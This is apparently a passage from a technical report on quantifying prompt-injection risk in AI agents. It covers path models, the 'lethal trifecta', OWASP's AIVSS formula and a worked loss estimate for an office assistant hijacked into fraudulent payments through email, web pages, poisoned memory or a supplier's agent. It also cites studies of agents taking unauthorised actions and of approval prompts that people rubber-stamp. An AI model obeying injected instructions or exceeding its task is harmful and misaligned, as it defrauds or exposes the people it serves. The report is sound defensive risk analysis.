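The scores do little to rank the attacks, since 13 of the 15 branches score exactly 7.5. Before any defences are in place, moving from single attacks to paths mostly fails to overcome the lack of variety that Mansour Bahar and Wazan found in CVSS scores, although Nagaraja and Bahsi had argued that it would. They reasonably put more weight on how the scores change when the hospital adds a control.

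Those changes depend on an odd rule. The injection step takes its difficulty from the majority of the preconditions, so if most ways in have high attack complexity, the injection does too. Four of the five ways in the table have low complexity. If researchers discovered three more, all of high complexity, the count would be four to four, and the rule treats a tie as high complexity. The injection's score would fall to 2.22 and the total from 7.5 to 5.9, although the attacker would have lost nothing and gained three options. A system's score should never improve because an attacker has more choices. Basing the difficulty on the easiest available way in would avoid this.

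### Harms that need a combination

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe attacks in which one tool sets up a step for another, so that each step looks harmless to a monitor. For example, one tool might write a file that a second tool later reads.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, named the best-known combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. An agent has the trifecta if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. This kind of theft needs all three, because the untrusted content carries the attacker's instruction, the access supplies the data and the outgoing channel delivers it.

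In October 2025, Meta introduced a design rule called the "Agents Rule of Two". Within a session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as with a person's approval.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting files and making payments. If the shop's assistant reads public email and pays refunds but can't see private data, it lacks one part of the trifecta but can still pay a fraudster. It passes the Rule of Two only if the analyst decides that the payment service isn't a sensitive system, and in that case the shop still loses 120 dollars a month to hostile emails. Both rules help catch dangerous designs early, but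 passing them doesn't reduce the expected loss to zero.

A sum over parts handles such combinations badly. If each part of the trifecta counts for one point, removing the only outgoing channel lowers the sum from 3 to 2, although the theft can no longer happen. A path model would lower the score to zero. When there are several outgoing channels, a sum that counts each one gives too much credit for closing one. In the booking example, blocking curl would lower that sum by a point, while a path model correctly leaves the score unchanged until the other easy routes are closed too.

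The sum R = Σᵢ wᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ avoids this problem if each term covers a complete harmful action and testers measure p on the whole system. Without an outgoing channel, the measured probability of a leak is zero at every entry point, so every leak term is zero. The analyst has to measure or recalculate p after each change. Subtracting a fixed number of points for a missing part would bring the error back.

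### Whether the surface grows as a product

The number of attack routes through an agent grows as the product of its entry points and tools, because every new tool is open to every existing entry point. Four entry points and five tools make 20 pairs, and a sixth tool adds four more. Memory adds delayed versions of the same routes.

Expected loss grows the same way only under particular conditions. If every entry point can trigger every harmful action with the same probability p, the sum becomes

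R = p × (Σᵢ wᵢ) × (Σₐ sₐ)

With 45 hostile items a month, a probability of 2%, and two harmful actions that cost 150 and 30 dollars, the loss is 45 × 0.02 × 180 = 162 dollars a month. Doubling both the number of hostile items and the total cost of the actions gives 648 dollars, four times as much.

In that calculation, each new action adds its own successes. But an attacker who can make the agent take only one action before the task ends will choose the most profitable one. If 2% of hostile items hijack the agent and every attacker chooses the refund, the loss is 45 × 0.02 × 150 = 135 dollars. Adding a tool could then change the result only if misusing it earns the attacker more than the refund does. Real systems probably fall between these two cases.

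The chance of at least one success grows even more slowly because it can't exceed 100%. In the OpenClaw tests under the permissive setting, going from one agent to seven multiplied the reported compromise rate by 3.6.

Developers can also reduce the number of entry point and tool pairs by splitting an agent into separate agents that cannot pass text to each other. One agent with four entry points and four tools has 16 pairs, while two separate agents with two entry points and two tools each have 8 in total. A metric that multiplied the total number of entry points by the total number of tools would give 16 in both cases.

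### Matching the rule to the decision

A final comparison shows how much the choice of rule can matter. System X has five entry points, each with a 10% chance of letting an attacker steal the customer database this year. System Y has one entry point with a 30% chance.

| Rule | System X | System Y | Worse system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.5 expected successes | 0.3 expected successes | X |
| Maximum | 10% | 30% | Y |
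| At least one success, independent | 41% | 30% | X |
| At least one success, fully dependent | 10% | 30% | Y |

If nobody has measured how failures at the five entry points depend on each other, the chance of at least one theft from system X could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. The lower limit is the largest single probability. The upper limit is the sum of the probabilities, which applies only if no two entry points ever fail in the same year. An honest analyst would report the range and say that the ranking of X and Y is unknown. Testing the same attacks at all five entry points could settle the ranking.

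| Decision | Suitable result |
|---|---|
| Budget for repeated losses, or set a limit on them | Sum of expected losses over complete harmful actions |
| Set a limit on a harm that can happen only once | Chance of at least one success, as a range |
| Make every entry point meet a minimum standard | Maximum |
| Decide where to put a defence | Path model, recalculated with the defence in place |
| Compare versions without agreeing on weights | Unreduced list of entry points and actions |

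The sum suits repeated losses because dependence between entry points does not affect it. It can hide one very weak entry point among many strong ones, which a maximum would reveal. However, if the shop closes four of five equally weak entry points, the maximum stays the same, so a team that has to lower it gets no credit until the fifth is closed.

A path model is best for choosing defences if the map is complete. A missing arrow can make a defence look as if it blocks everything. The sandbox would have looked that way if Van hamme and colleagues had mapped only the command-line route out. The marker phrases used to check the inventory can also show whether text or data still gets through after the defence is in place.

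The unreduced list should accompany any of these results, because an analyst can calculate a sum or a maximum from the list but can't recover the list from either. If the list shows which attacks succeeded at which entry points, others can also check the dependence. An analyst can use the list alone to rank two versions only if one is at least as good as the other in every row.

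## OWASP's scoring system for AI agents

An operator who lacks the data to estimate exposure, probability and harm separately may turn to a scoring system. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, offers one for AI agents called AIVSS. Huang announced version 0.8 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). That version dates from 19 March 2026 and appears to be the latest as of October. AIVSS rates each vulnerability in the agent where it occurs, not the whole attack surface, so an agent with ten known vulnerabilities gets ten scores. Each score starts from the vulnerability's CVSS 4.0 base score, rises with the agent's capabilities and falls with its defences.

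### Ten factors and one formula

The assessor rates ten features of the agent, called amplification factors. A feature scores 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is partial or limited, and 1 if it is fully present. The table shows what each feature needs to score 1 and its ratings in two of OWASP's ten worked examples.

| Factor | Condition for a rating of 1 | Tool misuse | Goal manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
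| Autonomy | Acts in production or critical systems without human approval | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools, such as control of databases or cloud services | 1 | 0 |
| Language | Plans and calls tools directly from natural-language prompts | 1 | 1 |
| Context | Makes decisions from broad signals about its surroundings | 1 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Varies widely in its actions, with weak guardrails | 1 | 1 |
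| Opacity | Leaves no way to trace why it acted | 1 | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeps memory across sessions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or cross between customers' accounts | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works in complex arrangements with other agents | 1 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0.5 | 1 |
| Factor sum | | 9 | 6.5 |

With F for the factor sum and C for the CVSS base score, the formula is

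AIVSS = (C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T) × M

The term 10 − C is the difference between the maximum score of 10 and the CVSS score, and the factors determine how much of it is added. The threat multiplier T is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if there is no known exploit. The mitigation factor M is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. All ten examples use T = 0.97 and M = 1.

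In the tool misuse example, an attacker gives malicious instructions to an agent through its public interface, and the agent uses internal code-generation tools to infect the company's systems. The CVSS score is 9.4, so

9.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 9.92, which rounds to 9.9.

In the goal manipulation example, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, so

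2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1.

AIVSS uses the CVSS severity bands, in which Low ends at 3.9, Medium at 6.9 and High at 8.9. Tool misuse remains Critical, while goal manipulation rises from Low to High.

### How much of the technical severity survives

Without mitigation, the formula can be rearranged as

AIVSS = 10 − (10 − C) × (1 − F/10 × T)

The factors therefore raise a flaw's score from its CVSS score toward 10. With a factor sum of 9 and a threat multiplier of 0.97, only 12.7% of the distance to 10 remains. A flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 then scores 9.0 and one with a CVSS score of 9.4 scores 9.9, so both are Critical and the gap between them falls from 7.3 points to 0.9. Even a CVSS score of 0, which means no impact, would become 8.7. If all ten factors are 1 and attackers are exploiting the flaw, it scores 10 regardless of its CVSS score.

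OWASP says that the uplift can significantly change the order of findings, and it wants teams to fix them in the new order. Under the formula, a 2.1 flaw in the agent just described outranks an 8.7 flaw in a program with none of the ten features. But in the ten worked examples, only one pair changes places. Cascading failures (CVSS 7.1) score 9.4 after the uplift, while identity impersonation (CVSS 7.4) scores 9.3.

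AIVSS mainly narrows the range of scores. Under CVSS, three of the ten examples are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. Under AIVSS, seven are Critical and three High. Since OWASP tells assessors to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, a team with these ten flaws would have seven top priorities instead of three.

### The ceiling set by mitigation

Because M multiplies the whole score, it also limits how high the score can go.

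| Defences | M | Highest possible score | Highest possible band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or absent | 1.00 | 10.0 | Critical |
| Partial | 0.83 | 8.3 | High |
| Strong | 0.67 | 6.7 | Medium |

If attackers are exploiting a flaw with a CVSS score of 10 in a fully autonomous agent, but the assessor rates the defences as strong, the flaw scores 6.7. It then ranks below the assistant's inaccurate answers.

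A mitigated score can also be lower than the CVSS score it started from, although OWASP describes the CVSS score as the baseline risk floor. The security company Spektion gives the example of a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0 and a factor sum of 7, which scores 7.2 with partial mitigation. With strong mitigation, it would score 5.8.

These ceilings matter for release decisions because OWASP recommends approval checkpoints for high-risk agents. A company that blocked only releases with Critical findings would never block an agent with partial mitigation. The partial rating is easy to get because it covers defences that are incomplete, unreliable or untested against realistic attacks. In the same document, OWASP tells assessors to assume weak mitigation unless they can demonstrate effective, validated defences. That rule would exclude much of what the partial rating covers.

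The result can also depend on where the assessor records a defence. If a person has to approve every action in the tool misuse example, the autonomy rating drops from 1 to 0 and the factor sum from 9 to 8. The score falls from 9.92 to 9.87, so the published score is still 9.9 after rounding. If the assessor also counts the approval step as strong mitigation, the score drops to 6.6 and the flaw moves from Critical to Medium.

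### The case for the uplift

OWASP argues that an agent's ability to plan, use tools and remember makes an ordinary flaw more damaging. Its example is an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. A factor sum of 5 would raise the flaw's score to 9.0.

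The premise is sound. The shop's assistant, for example, became more dangerous when it gained a refund tool. But the scoring system can count the same connection twice. CVSS 4.0 already rates the harm to subsequent systems, and OWASP tells assessors to include every system the agent can reach through its tools and other agents. In the tool misuse example, the agent's connection to internal development tools leads to High ratings for subsequent systems and to maximum scores for the tools and multi-agent factors.

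The formula can add at most the difference between the starting score and 10, so tool misuse gains 0.5 points and goal manipulation gains 5.0. This also fits poorly with the argument that an agent's capabilities multiply damage, which implies that they should add most where the damage is already greatest. The goal manipulation example involves no relevant tools, and OWASP itself calls the scenario low-impact.

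When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of focusing on a patch. This is good advice for prompt injection, which no patch is likely to remove. But the formula exaggerates the case for these restrictions. With a factor sum of 6.5, a fix that reduced the CVSS score to 0 would still leave an AIVSS score of 6.3, even though no vulnerability remained.

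### Where the ratings and constants come from

Each factor counts for a tenth of the sum, and OWASP gives no evidence that they matter equally. It lists the most important factors for each type of risk, such as autonomy, tools and language for tool misuse, but the formula doesn't use the list. Some factors also do little to distinguish cases, since OWASP rates opacity 1 in all ten examples and autonomy 1 in nine.

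Assessors could disagree about what the rubric asks them to rate. It defines a 0 as the absence of a feature from the agent, but several examples use a 0 when the feature plays no part in the attack. In one example, agents' actions are missing from the logs, and language and context are rated 0 because the fault is in the code. If those agents did plan from natural-language prompts and use broad context, both factors would be rated 1 under the rubric's definitions, raising the score from 8.3 (High) to 9.2 (Critical). In the identity impersonation example, the ratings describe the attacker's own deepfake agent, so they provide little information about the system under attack.

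A half-point difference on one factor can change the severity band. The goal manipulation example gets a 1 for self-modification because the agent updates its own goal. But the rubric reserves a 1 for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, and gives 0.5 to those that can change only their prompts or settings. With a 0.5, the example would score 6.7, which is Medium.

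OWASP sets the threat multiplier almost as high for a published exploit (0.97) as for an active attack because many attacks on agents are plain text that anyone can copy, and because attackers can use AI to turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit. These reasons support a small difference but not the specific value of 0.97, and OWASP gives no similar explanation for the 0.50 it assigns to flaws without a known exploit. The multiplier also does not account for how often an exploit works.

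T affects only the uplift, so an active attack hardly changes the score of a severe flaw. Tool misuse would score 9.7 with no known exploit and 9.9 under active attack. A flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 and the same factor sum of 9 would go from 5.7 to 9.2.

The lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, reflects a judgement that no defence can remove all the risk an agent adds. OWASP calls the value a provisional anchor that its designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work. The measured effects of defences vary far more than the factor's three levels allow. In Anthropic's browser tests, auto mode cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 almost 400-fold, but an assessor could give it the same 0.67 as a defence that cut successful attacks by 90%.

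### What changed between versions

The 2025 version shows how much the scores depend on the designers' choices. In version 0.5, OWASP averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, then multiplied the result by the threat multiplier. It suggested a multiplier of 0.91 for flaws with no known exploit, compared with 0.50 in version 0.8. OWASP also said it had adjusted the factor sums to match a specified risk ranking, so the scores were not independent evidence for that ranking.

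Nine of the ten examples have essentially the same scenario and the same CVSS score in both versions. The table shows the two whose AIVSS scores rose most.

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum, 0.5 | Score, 0.5 | Factor sum, 0.8 | Score, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised software library | 9.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 (Medium) | 6.5 | 9.7 (Critical) |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 4.0 | 3.0 (Low) | 6.5 | 7.1 (High) |

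In the earlier version, OWASP argued that an agent's capabilities barely amplify the harm from a compromised library, because the agent is the victim of an ordinary software attack. But version 0.8 rates six of the ten factors at 1 for the same attack. The new formula has an even larger effect than these ratings, since applying it to the old factor sums would give 9.4 for the library and 5.2 for goal manipulation.

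The revision followed more than 1,000 public comments. Both changes may be improvements, since the earlier average rated a complete takeover of the host computer as a Medium finding, which was hard to defend. But a company that set a release limit using version 0.5 could not keep the same limit under version 0.8.

### The contributor survey

In December 2025, the project asked its contributors to rank the ten types of risk by severity. They put access control violations first, followed closely by insecure interaction with critical systems and by goal manipulation. Untraceability and cascading failures ranked lower on average. OWASP describes the survey as one source of evidence among many and as an external validation signal, but the respondents were not external because they had contributed to the framework.

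The survey ranking also fits poorly with the rest of the document. OWASP says it lists the ten risks in descending order of expert-assessed severity, yet goal manipulation comes last on that list and has the lowest score of the worked examples. Each example covers only one scenario, so a low score doesn't prove that the whole category is mild, but the mismatch means the survey can't be used to confirm the scores.

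The highest and lowest average ratings differed by only 31% of the available range. OWASP takes this small difference as support for treating the risks as interdependent and for using a weighted score with several factors, though its formula gives every factor the same weight. The averages would also be close together if the experts disagreed, because a risk that half of them rank first and half rank last has the same average as one that everyone ranks in the middle. The experts ranked types of risk, so their answers provide no evidence for the equal weights, the threat multipliers or the mitigation factors.

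### A warning against averages, and an average in the formula

OWASP warns assessors not to average AIVSS scores across findings, because the scores are ordinal and their average has no meaningful interpretation. For the same reason, AIVSS scores can't be used to calculate a total for the attack surface. The shop could not get a meaningful quantity by adding up the scores of its vulnerabilities, or by multiplying one score by the number of hostile emails it receives.

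The formula also averages ratings that give only an order. F/10 is the average of ten ratings of "none", "partial" or "full". The formula multiplies this average by 10 minus a CVSS score, as if each scale had equal steps.

The choice of 0.5 for "partial" is therefore as arbitrary as the steps between privilege levels in the file server comparison. If "partial" counted as 0.3, goal manipulation would score 6.9 and drop to Medium. If it counted as 0.6, the example in which an employee poisons a public relations agent's document collection would rise from 8.9 to 9.0 and become Critical. In both cases, the order of the three ratings would stay the same.

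OWASP advises reading a score's band rather than its decimals. This hides small changes within a band but not those that cross into another. Under this advice, the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 is meaningful, while the much larger difference between 7.2 and 8.8 is not, since both scores fall in the same band.

### The planned decision tree

OWASP is also working with companies and academics on a companion to AIVSS based on SSVC, one of the four scales that Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested. An SSVC assessor sets a priority by answering a series of questions. The companion would turn AIVSS severity bands into decisions suited to a particular organisation.

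A decision tree avoids arithmetic on ranks, because each answer only determines the next branch. It also lets designers treat a combination of traits differently from each trait alone. For example, a tree could send an agent to urgent review only if it both reads untrusted text and has powerful tools, whereas AIVSS adds the same amount for powerful tools whether or not the agent reads untrusted text. But if the tree starts from an AIVSS band, it has the same problems as that band, so half a point for self-modification would send the goal manipulation example down a different branch.

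An online tool, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, already implements a version of the method. The assessor marks factors as present, absent or unsure, and the tool sorts risks into numbered priorities. The "unsure" option improves on AIVSS, where an assessor who doesn't know whether an agent keeps long-term memory still has to choose a number. However, the tool accepts scores from any version of CVSS, while OWASP requires version 4.0 for AIVSS because it considers scores from version 3.1 not directly comparable. A team that uses both therefore has to check that it enters the same CVSS score for each flaw in both.

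## A complete worked measurement

A company can use the sum R = Σᵢ wᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ to calculate how much money a defence would save, provided it estimates all three inputs for every entry point. An AIVSS score can't be used for this because it has no unit. In the example below, a hypothetical company calculates R for its office assistant and uses the result to choose between two defences. The inputs are all illustrative; published data loosely support a few of them, and the rest are invented.

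### The assistant and its five entry points

The assistant answers email, browses the web, looks things up in the company wiki, keeps notes that staff can also edit, and exchanges messages with a supplier's ordering agent. It can also pay invoices, and the harmful action in this example is paying a fraudster. A planted note costs the company more than a malicious email because it can misdirect several payments before anyone notices. An attack through the supplier's agent costs the company the most because that agent handles the largest orders.

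| Entry point | Hostile items read a month | Success probability | Loss per success ($ thousand) | Expected loss a month ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 20 | 0.01 | 50 | 10 |
| Web pages | 5 | 0.02 | 50 | 5 |
| Company wiki | 0.2 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Memory | 0.1 | 0.3 | 100 | 3 |
| Supplier's agent | 0.05 | 0.2 | 200 | 2 |
| Total | | | | 20.5 |

The email probability has the best support. In the first phase of the *LLMail-Inject* contest, 3,018 of 370,724 submitted emails (0.8%) made the simulated assistant send the message the attacker wanted. In the second phase, against improved defences, 306 of 90,916 (0.3%) did. Both totals include emails that the detectors caught or the search never returned. In the first phase, about 180,000 emails reached the model undetected, and about 1.7% of those succeeded. The 1.7% rate is the better figure if the exposure weight counts only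 emails that get past the filter. The contest used older models, and its attackers knew which defences they faced. Newer results range from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models in a public competition (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026).

The losses are plausible for payment fraud. Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report* lists 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, in which fraudsters use email to trick companies into sending money, with losses totaling $3.046 billion. That is about $123,000 per complaint, though victims of small frauds may be less likely to complain.

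The figure of five hostile web pages a month is probably too high. Khodayari and colleagues found fewer than 10 such pages per million, and at that rate the assistant would have to read more than 500,000 pages a month to encounter five.

### Two possible changes

Change A requires a person to confirm any payment the assistant proposes while text from an email or web page is in its context. The company assumes staff will refuse four out of five fraudulent payments, which cuts the success probability for email and web pages to a fifth of its previous value. Change B removes the assistant's memory and disconnects the supplier's agent.

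| Expected loss a month ($ thousand) | Now | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Web pages | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Company wiki | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Memory | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Supplier's agent | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20.5 | 8.5 | 15.5 |

Change A saves $12,000 a month and change B saves $5,000. B would look better on a count of entry points, because it leaves three instead of five. But that count weights the supplier's agent and the mailbox equally, although the assistant reads 400 hostile emails for every hostile message from the agent. The two changes affect different rows, so their savings add up, and making both would leave $3,500 a month.

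The company also has to pay for the staff time that confirmations take. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people approve or refuse each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. They averaged about 8 seconds per action. At that speed, 5,000 confirmations a month would take 11 hours and cost about $600 at $55 an hour, far less than A's advantage of $7,000. Yan's participants also refused about 6% of the actions that their task required, so some genuine invoices would go unpaid until someone noticed. Change B would take away two features that staff use, but the company has not estimated the cost of losing them.

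### How far the email probability can fall

Email accounts for almost half of the total, and its success probability is uncertain. If p is that probability, the monthly totals in thousands of dollars are

A: 20 × (p/5) × 50 + 6.5 = 200p + 6.5

B: 20 × p × 50 + 5.5 = 1,000p + 5.5

The 6.5 and 5.5 are the losses from the other rows under each change. The two totals are equal when 800p = 1, so the break-even value is p = 0.00125.

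| Email success probability | Change A | Change B | Better change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.7 | 6.5 | B |
| 0.00125 | 6.75 | 6.75 | Neither |
| 0.01 | 8.5 | 15.5 | A |
| 0.05 | 16.5 | 55.5 | A |

Economists use the same calculation to judge public spending. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) calls the break-even point a switching value. In its example, a project with an initial cost of £2,000,000 stops being worthwhile if that cost reaches £2,582,000. A reader can judge whether a 29% overrun is likely without agreeing on an exact forecast. Similarly, the company needs to know only whether p is above 0.00125. If the company adds the $600 for staff time to A's total, the break-even value rises to 0.002.

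The company would need 2,400 trials with no successes to bring the 95% upper limit on p down to 0.00125, by the 3/n rule (3/0.00125 = 2,400). It would need about 3,700 for a 99% limit. A single success in 2,400 trials would raise the 95% limit to about 0.002. Even if p were actually 0.001, where B is slightly better, all 2,400 attacks would fail only about 9% of the time, so the test would usually be inconclusive.

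Published tests are much too small for this purpose. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an evaluation that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models when auto mode was on. The upper limit on the success rate is about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, and the upper limit on the share of scenarios in which an attack could succeed is about 4%. Without auto mode, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded, which is below the break-even value. However, Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, so this rate may be too low.

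It is easier to show that p is above the break-even value of 0.125%. Three successes in 300 trials would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 2.9%, which is entirely above that value.

The company may not need to run either test. Even if no email ever succeeded, B would be better by only $1,000 a month, whereas A would be better by $39,000 at p = 0.05. If the other inputs are right, A is the safer choice for a company that is unsure about email.

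### Break-even points for the other inputs

Change A saves 80% of the losses from email and web pages, and change B saves all the losses from memory and the supplier's agent. A is therefore better as long as

0.8 × (email + web pages) > memory + supplier's agent

With the current figures, that is 12 > 5. The next table varies one input at a time.

| Input | Estimate | Break-even value | Change needed |
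|---|---|---|---|
| Email success probability | 0.01 | 0.00125 | Divide by 8 |
| Hostile emails a month | 20 | 2.5 | Divide by 8 |
| Hostile web pages a month | 5 | None | A is better at any value |
| Planted notes a month | 0.1 | 0.33 | Multiply by 3.3 |
| Hostile messages a month from the supplier's agent | 0.05 | 0.225 | Multiply by 4.5 |
| Fraudulent payments that staff refuse | 80% | 33% | Divide by 2.4 |

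The wiki does not appear because neither change affects it. A change in the number of hostile web pages alone cannot reverse the choice. The choice is most sensitive to how many fraudulent payments staff refuse, which testers cannot measure by attacking the model.

Each break-even value assumes that the other estimates are right. If the assistant reads 6,000 web pages a month, the average rate of injections implies fewer than 0.06 hostile pages instead of 5. Change A is still better, by about $3,000 a month, but the break-even value for the email probability rises from 0.00125 to about 0.0062. Change B would then be better if the email probability matched the success rate in the second phase of *LLMail-Inject*.

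### If a loss can happen only once

The sum counts each successful attack as a separate loss, which suits fraudulent payments but not the theft of a file. The result changes if attacks through email, web pages and the wiki steal the company's $50,000 client list instead of triggering payments.

Attackers currently succeed through these three entry points an average of 0.31 times a month, or 3.72 times a year. Change A reduces this to 0.84 times a year, and change B leaves it the same. If successes are independent and average m a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−m), which is 98% for 3.72 and 57% for 0.84. Memory and the supplier's agent still lead to repeated fraudulent payments, which cost $60,000 a year.

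| Expected loss a year ($ thousand) | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Every success is a separate loss | 102 | 186 |
| The client list can be stolen only once | 0.57 × 50 + 60 = 88 | 0.98 × 50 = 49 |

Change B is now better by about $39,000 a year. With so many attempts, the thieves will probably get the list under either change, so A's lower success rate is worth much less than before.

### If emails can plant notes

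The estimate of 0.1 planted notes a month assumes that attackers can reach the notes only by editing them directly, for example with a stolen staff account. But the assistant also writes notes about what it reads, so an attacker may also be able to plant one by sending a hostile email. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, found that success varies substantially between memory systems, so the company can't use a rate measured on another product.

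The choice would reverse if more than about 0.9% of the hostile emails and web pages left a note in memory. The assistant reads 25 of these a month. If 2% left a note, they would add 0.5 notes to the existing 0.1, and the expected loss from memory would rise from $3,000 to $18,000 a month. Change A would then leave a total expected loss of $23,500 a month, and change B $15,500. These delayed attacks count only under memory, not under email.

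Change A misses these attacks because the original email is no longer in the context when the assistant loads the note weeks later. Filters may not help, since *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. The company could instead require confirmation whenever the context contains a stored note. If staff still refused four out of five fraudulent payments, the expected loss from memory would fall from $18,000 to $3,600, and the total under A to $9,100.

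### If people approve without reading

If staff refuse a share c of the fraudulent payments that change A asks them to confirm, the total under A is 20.5 − 15c. Two experiments suggest that the assumed 80% is too high.

| Basis for c | Share refused | Total under A ($ thousand) | Break-even email probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's assumption | 80% | 8.5 | 0.00125 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 59.6% | 11.6 | 0.0034 |
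| Anthropic, all testers | 13.6% | 18.5 | 0.032 |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | 19.8 | 0.095 |

Change B leaves 15.5, so change A is better at the rate in Yan's study and worse at either of Anthropic's rates. Yan's participants supervised an assistant that sometimes went beyond its task, and they approved 96 of its 238 unauthorised actions. Their answers depended on the action, with 12% refusing an unrequested call to the airport and 79% refusing a public post saying that the user was travelling.

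Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts with its own automatic check. The testers were also not protecting their own files, so they may have refused less often than staff spending their employer's money would.

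Anthropic's test is still closer to the office in how often unauthorised actions appear. In Yan's study, 7 of the 18 actions were unauthorised, so participants had frequent reminders to stay alert. The office assistant would propose 0.3 fraudulent payments a month among 5,000 confirmations, or about one in 17,000, so staff would have approved thousands of genuine invoices before they saw a false one.

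Even careful staff may lack the information they need. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the evidence for judging an action may lie outside the action. A prompt that shows the payee and the amount does not reveal that the account number came from a stranger's email. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompts did not show what the action would do.

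The company could ask for confirmation only when a payment goes to a new account, and show where the account number came from. It could then measure the refusal rate by mixing 100 dummy frauds into the real requests over several months. That many would be enough to distinguish a refusal rate of 80% from one of 33%, and would take far less work than 2,400 attacks by email. An automatic check is another option. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and one that did as well on payments would reduce the total under A to about $7,200 a month.

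### The report on one page

A manager choosing between A and B needs the total and the assumptions behind it in one place. The company's report could begin with the inventory. The report's ranges come from varying only the success probabilities, and those for entry points other than email are guesses.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | Success probability (range) | Expected loss a month, $ thousand (range) |
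|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone | 0.01 (0.001–0.05) | 10 (1–50) |
| Web pages | Anyone with a website | 0.02 (0.004–0.08) | 5 (1–20) |
| Company wiki | Staff | 0.05 (0.01–0.2) | 0.5 (0.1–2) |
| Memory | Staff, and perhaps anyone through email or web pages | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) | 3 (1–6) |
| Supplier's agent | The supplier, and anyone whose text its agent reads | 0.2 (0.05–0.5) | 2 (0.5–5) |

The rest of the page gives the results and their limits.

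| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Office assistant 4.2, with the model version, settings, system prompt, tools and filters listed |
| Date of measurement | 1 October 2026 |
| Expected loss now | $20,500 a month (3,600 to 83,000) |
| With change A | $8,500 a month (2,000 to 27,000) |
| With change B | $15,500 a month (2,100 to 72,000) |
| Advantage of A over B | $7,000 a month (−9,400 to 54,500) |
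| Break-even points | Email success probability 0.00125; planted notes 0.33 a month; fraudulent payments refused 33% |
| Untested assumptions | Every success is a separate loss; emails and web pages plant no notes; staff refuse 80% of fraudulent payments |
| Largest plausible loss | $1 million, the assistant's monthly payment limit |
| Exclusions | Tampered models and plugins, misuse by staff, gradual drift in memory, wrong answers, cost of either change |

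The low end of each total's range is calculated with every input at its low end, and the high end with every input at its high end, so the ranges are outer limits, not confidence intervals. One change may still be better than the other even though the ranges for A and B overlap almost completely, because both totals rise and fall with the same email and web figures. The company therefore has to calculate the range for the difference separately.

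The version and date matter because a new model can make the estimates obsolete. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites a browser test by Anthropic in which attacks succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% against its successor, Sonnet 4.6. If an update to the office assistant cut the success rate of email and web attacks by the same factor of 38, but attacks through its notes and the supplier's agent succeeded as often as before, the total would be about $5,600 a month under A and $900 under B. The Trajectory Labs evaluation names the releases it tested, Claude Code v2.1.205 and Codex v0.144.5. By the time Anthropic published the results, OpenAI had released a new version of the Codex feature that reviews actions automatically, and Anthropic noted that this could change the results.

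## Calibrating the metric and testing whether it works

The office assistant's expected loss of $20,500 a month is based on illustrative inputs. Calibration would replace them with values that match what happens in practice. The inputs imply 0.35 successful attacks a month, so 100 companies with similar assistants should have about 35 a month in total. Checking this requires data from many companies. Other tests need only a second analyst or an afternoon of recalculation, and a metric that fails them is not worth calibrating.

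### The counts that calibration needs

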